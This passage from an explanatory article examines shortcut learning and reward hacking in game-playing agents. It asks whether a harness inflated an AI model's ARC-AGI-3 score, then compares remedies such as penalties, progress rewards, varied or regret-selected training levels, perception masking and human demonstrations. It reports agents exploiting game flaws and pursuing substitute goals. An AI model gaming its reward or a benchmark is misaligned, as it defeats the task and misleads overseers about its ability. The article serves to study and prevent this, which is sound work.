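| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap alone doesn't show that Astra took a shortcut. The games and available actions were the same in both tests, but the model could use more of its earlier thinking in one than in the other. A person working from brief notes, with no memory of how they arrived at them, would probably do worse too, and we wouldn't call remembering a shortcut. To attribute the higher score to a shortcut, we would need evidence that the Provider Adapter let the model skip some of the exploring and planning that the games are meant to require.

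A harness can give an agent shortcuts if its makers write hints or strategies into it, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation distrusts harnesses made for its games. In one game, the model Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while working on three other public games. In a second game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. That seems too strong, because neither game was one of the three, so the harness did carry over to one new game.

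The way a game is presented can also affect an agent's score, even when the agent takes no shortcut. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of the grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level. A preview version of that model had scored 0.40% on the private games. The comparison is rough, since the private games are harder and the text versions couldn't reproduce the spatial puzzles exactly. Still, the low score may partly reflect difficulty reading grids rather than an inability to work out rules.

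The choice of harness does matter when comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

We have better evidence about how Astra played. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This rules out blind trial and error as its usual method, but not exploits, which also save actions. Astra's notes are more informative, because they record where objects are, what each control does and which steps to take next, as we would expect from a player that had worked out the rules. But ARC Prize chose the examples it published, and at least some of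 them come from public games. A stronger test would be to change one rule, such as what a button does, in a game Astra has already solved and see whether it notices and revises its plan.

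## What keeps an agent from learning the shortcut?

Designers can repair the game, remove or penalise an action, change the reward, vary the training levels, limit what the agent perceives, or start training from recordings of human play. These remedies would affect the corridor of ten enemies differently.

| Remedy | In the corridor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the game | Lower the ceiling | Someone has to notice the exploit first |
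| Remove the action | Forbid jumping | The agent can't cross gaps either |
| Penalise the action | Deduct points for each jump | Useful jumps cost points too |
| Change the reward | Pay only for defeated enemies | A beginner earns its first reward much later |
| Vary the levels | Make some enemies too tall to jump over | Someone has to build the right levels |
| Limit perception | Little help, since the jumper only has to see an enemy | Useful information may disappear |
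| Start from human play | Copy people who fight | People who jump would teach jumping |

Researchers have measured the effect of varied levels in some detail, but most of the evidence on repairs comes from single cases.

### Why one repair leads to another

When designers remove an exploit, the agent learns whichever remaining option earns the most, which may be another exploit. Suppose an agent in the corridor can also slip past an enemy that is turning round, and succeeds 92% of the time. Lowering the ceiling stops the jump, but slipping past still beats fighting, which works 90% of the time. The agent's expected score falls from 7.62 to 6.50, still above the fighter's 5.86, so someone looking only at the score might think the repair had worked.

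An agent with a very good exploit gets little practice at weaker ones, so designers may not see the weaker ones until they have removed the first. In hide-and-seek, enclosing the playground stopped the hiders from running away forever, but agents later found faults in how the simulator handled boxes and ramps. Changing the boundary in SMAC likewise dealt with one way of avoiding the battle but left other flaws in the benchmark. After each repair, it makes sense to measure the intended skill again as well as check that the old exploit is gone.

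### Removing an action or charging for it

Removing an action is easy and harmless if the action does nothing. Delfosse and colleagues let experts remove fire, left and right from Pong, where only up and down move the paddle. Jumping is different because the corridor's designers included it for crossing gaps. The designers could forbid jumping only near enemies, but that would still rule out legitimate moves, such as jumping back to dodge a blow.

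Penalising jumps leaves the action available to the agent. In the corridor, the penalty has to exceed about 0.33 points per jump to make fighting the better choice at every enemy. If the same penalty applies everywhere, the agent will also stop jumping across any gap with less than that much reward on the other side. Penalising only the unwanted jumps would be better, as researchers did when they subtracted reward for a language model's unnecessary web searches, but this requires a way to judge which uses are unnecessary.

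### Rewarding the intended goal

To stop Kangaroo agents from punching monkeys instead of climbing, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance between the mother kangaroo and her joey. Agents trained with this reward completed the level, but experts had also removed features they considered unimportant from these agents' input. Comparing them with agents trained without either change therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

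A reward for distance can create a new exploit if it pays the agent for being near the joey, because the agent could stand nearby and keep collecting. Paying for progress avoids this. Let dₜ be the distance after step t, and reward each step with dₜ₋₁ − dₜ. Over T steps, these rewards add up to

d₀ − d_T

so walking back and forth earns nothing overall. (This ignores discounting.) The designer still has to know the goal and be able to measure the distance to it. A new reward also wouldn't have helped much in Pong, where the original reward was already correct and the agents were following the wrong object.

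### How many levels have to be different?

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random, instead of at the right-hand end, in different shares of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels made agents go for the coin much more reliably, and larger shares helped more. For an agent trained on 100,000 levels, as in a later study called *CoinRun* (2023), 2% would be 2,000 levels.

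jbkjr and Langosco (2021) also described the experiment in a blog post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. A commenter there read the chart as showing that 2% cut the number of times agents ran past the coin to a third. The commenter also asked why agents died or got stuck more often as more coins moved. One guess was that a few displaced coins teach an agent that running right isn't enough before it can do anything better. If so, a small dose could make an agent less competent for a while.

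An agent can also hit a coin that has been moved by accident. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained only with coins at the end of the level still got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where it had been moved. This was only 3.63% better than a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with one that could not see the coin.

Shah and colleagues found that spreading the displaced coins over just the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it. One possible reason is that going to the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin gets no reward.

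In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used three other maze games to measure what share of training levels must separate the intended goal from a substitute goal to prevent shortcut learning. They trained agents on a fixed mix of these levels and ordinary ones.

| Game | Substitute goal | Share of separating levels needed |
|---|---|---|
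| CoinRun | Run right | 2% greatly helped |
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys, even unneeded ones | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |

The first row comes from the earlier experiment, so the comparison is rough. Still, no single dose works for every game.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training with a small share of separating levels can fail. If rewards range from 0 to 1, an agent that always pursues the substitute goal loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α, the share of separating levels. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average reward, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with the agent still pursuing the substitute goal. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible.

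### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

Instead of waiting for rare levels to turn up, a training program can look for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods based on regret, the gap between the best expected reward possible on a level and what the agent earns there. For policy π on level θ, this is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is expected reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner. The training program finds such levels and uses them more often, until the mouse goes for the cheese.

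In theory, training aims to minimize the agent's regret on the worst mix of levels the program could choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. This guarantee assumes that the program can find the worst mix, that the available levels include ones that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

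Real methods only approximate this. One tested method stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes similar new levels by slightly changing stored ones. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the original levels separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest combination, ACCEL with a program that calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

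Calculating the best possible reward requires solving each level, which is rarely practical. The alternative was to estimate it as the highest reward any attempt had earned on that level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Agents seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimate probably made those levels look less useful than they were.

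This could happen in the corridor. Under a low ceiling, a jumper scores 0 and a fighter scores 5.86, so the jumper's true regret is 5.86. But if no attempt has got past an enemy there, the highest recorded score is also 0. The estimated regret is then zero, and the program has no basis for selecting the level that would expose the problem.

Even a perfect estimate of regret wouldn't stop the agent from jumping in the original corridor, because no policy scores higher there and the agent's true regret is zero. The method seems best suited to agents that pursue the wrong goal despite a correct reward. It can't help when the reward favours the shortcut, as it did for the boat in CoastRunners.

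Choosing levels adaptively can also lower performance when there is no shortcut to remove. *DRED* (2024) reports that in 3 of 16 Procgen games, one such method did no better on test levels than choosing them uniformly, and did worse on the training levels. In one of those games, Miner, adding more levels didn't solve the problem.

### When practice without noise works better

More variation in training isn't always better. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained without noise sometimes did better in noisy tests than agents trained with noise. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might learn the basics faster indoors, away from the wind.

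The researchers built 60 small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In some, they added noise to the probabilities of what happens next, so a ghost could occasionally end up where no legal move would take it. They trained 500 agents for each condition and compared the average rewards. The effect also appeared with a more meaningful change, in which Pac-Man ghosts could teleport. Agents trained against ordinary random ghosts did better against the teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ones.

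Training under the test conditions worked better in other cases, typically when the two kinds of agent had tried different actions or met different situations in training. Most of the experiments used simple methods that store a separate value for each action in each situation. Bono and colleagues report consistent results using DQN in Pac-Man, but this is limited evidence about larger games.

These results measure reward under noise, not reliance on shortcuts, so they don't contradict the CoinRun experiments. Random disturbances don't separate the coin from the end of the level, so an agent could cope well with noise and still run past a displaced coin. The study does suggest that variation can make basic skills harder to learn, which gives designers some reason to add the variation that separates two goals rather than as much variation as possible.

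### Changing what the agent perceives

The simplest way to stop an agent from using a misleading object is to hide it during training. Delfosse and colleagues did this in Pong by deleting the opponent from their SCoBots agents' list of objects. The agents could then play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent had trouble catching. This strategy is reasonable against that opponent, but it may depend on the opponent's weakness.

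Deleting an object has much the same drawback as removing an action, since a good player might watch the opponent to decide where to aim. It also requires someone to recognise which object is misleading, and a reliable way of finding objects. The SCoBots read their objects from the game's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others slightly, a neural-network version of the agents had noticeable trouble only in Kangaroo. SCoBots took 7.5 hours to train on average, compared with 10.8 for pixel agents. But a list of objects can't describe a maze well, which limits the approach in games such as Ms. Pac-Man.

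In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) introduced OCCAM, a less selective method that blacks out the background and keeps the objects. Its object masks preserve the objects' appearance, while its binary masks replace each object with a white box. The table gives scores for agents trained with PPO on the original games, including agents that received a list of objects instead of an image.

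| Game | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96.3 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Boxing, new colours | −2.4 | 76.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| Breakout | 290.3 | 323.8 | 360.0 | 48.8 |
| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 52.2 | 170.5 | 348.6 | 47.2 |
| Freeway | 31.8 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 30.4 |
| Freeway, black cars | 23.1 | 22.4 | 33.4 | 30.3 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
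| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | −4.4 | 20.0 | 11.3 | −21.0 |

Binary masks almost eliminated the drop in performance caused by new colours, because they replace objects with white boxes whatever their colour. The boxes still show whether the cars are moving, and when the cars were stopped, none of the masked agents in the table completed a crossing.

The Pong results are more interesting because nobody told the masked agents to ignore the opponent. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the masks, together with the network's tendency to combine nearby parts of an image, favoured the ball, which touches the agent's paddle. The network's structure can't be enough by itself, because the pixel agent had it too. A list of objects isn't enough either, since the agent given one lost every point once the opponent stopped moving. The SCoBots therefore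 probably improved because the opponent was deleted, not because they used a list.

The training method also matters. C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average, used ordinary pixels and scored 18.0 against the opponent that stops. With the cars stopped in Freeway, it scored 33.1, close to its original 34.0. The researchers tested only three training runs of each kind, but these results suggest that not every difference comes from what the agent sees.

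Hiding information from an agent can create a new weakness, as it did in River Raid. The masks removed the river as well as the background, yet the masked agents scored about as well as the pixel agent in the original game, presumably because they had learned the river's course by playing. When the researchers made the river straight, the score of the agent with object masks fell from 7,939 to 2,904, while the pixel agent's score fell only from 7,849 to 6,689. Hiding the river had apparently made the agent rely on a memorised route.

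### Starting from human play

An agent that begins by copying people may learn the intended skill before it discovers the shortcut. OpenAI's early-game Minecraft model, which was less likely to learn phantom crafting, may be an example. In the corridor, suppose that copying produces an agent that fights 97% of the time, jumps 1% and does something useless 2%. Its average reward per enemy, r̄, is about 0.88. The formula p(r − r̄) then gives a push of 0.0170 towards fighting and 0.0007 towards jumping, which is about 25 times smaller.

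Human play gives fighting the head start that jumping had in an untrained agent. But this only delays the shortcut, because jumping still earns more and the agent would switch to it with enough training on the exact gradient. If the intended skill earned more than the shortcut, the same head start could solve the problem permanently.

### A corridor with some tall enemies

The corridor's designers could instead make some enemies too tall to jump over but no harder to fight. Suppose each enemy has the same chance of being tall, independently of the others. The table gives the expected score of three policies.

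| Share of tall enemies | Always jump | Always fight | Jump over short ones, fight tall ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.62 | 5.86 | 7.62 |
| 1% | 7.25 | 5.86 | 7.60 |
| 5% | 5.94 | 5.86 | 7.52 |
| 20% | 2.96 | 5.86 | 7.23 |

When 1% of enemies are tall, an agent that always jumps loses only about 5% of the best possible score, so training might never correct this habit. When 20% are tall, the agent loses more than half, so 20% seems a sensible starting point, though a real agent might need more or less.

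Tall enemies should appear from the start of training. An agent that has already learned to jump 97% of the time, and picks each of the other actions 1% of the time, completes the sequence left, right, strike about once in a million attempts. If it treats tall enemies like short ones, it will have almost no successes against them to learn from. The designers should also vary the enemies' colour and position independently of their height. If every tall enemy were red, the agent could learn to fight red enemies rather than tall ones.

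This mix of tall and short enemies would teach an agent to recognise tall enemies and fight them, but not to fight short ones, because jumping over those still works better. Masking the jump action when the agent meets a short enemy would show whether it can use the fighting skill it learned on tall ones.

Fighting would become the best choice everywhere if 20% of enemies were tall and the agent couldn't tell them from short ones before acting, as with the low ceilings considered earlier. But the agent would still only be choosing what works most often, and it would stop fighting if it found another way past enemies that worked more than 90% of the time.
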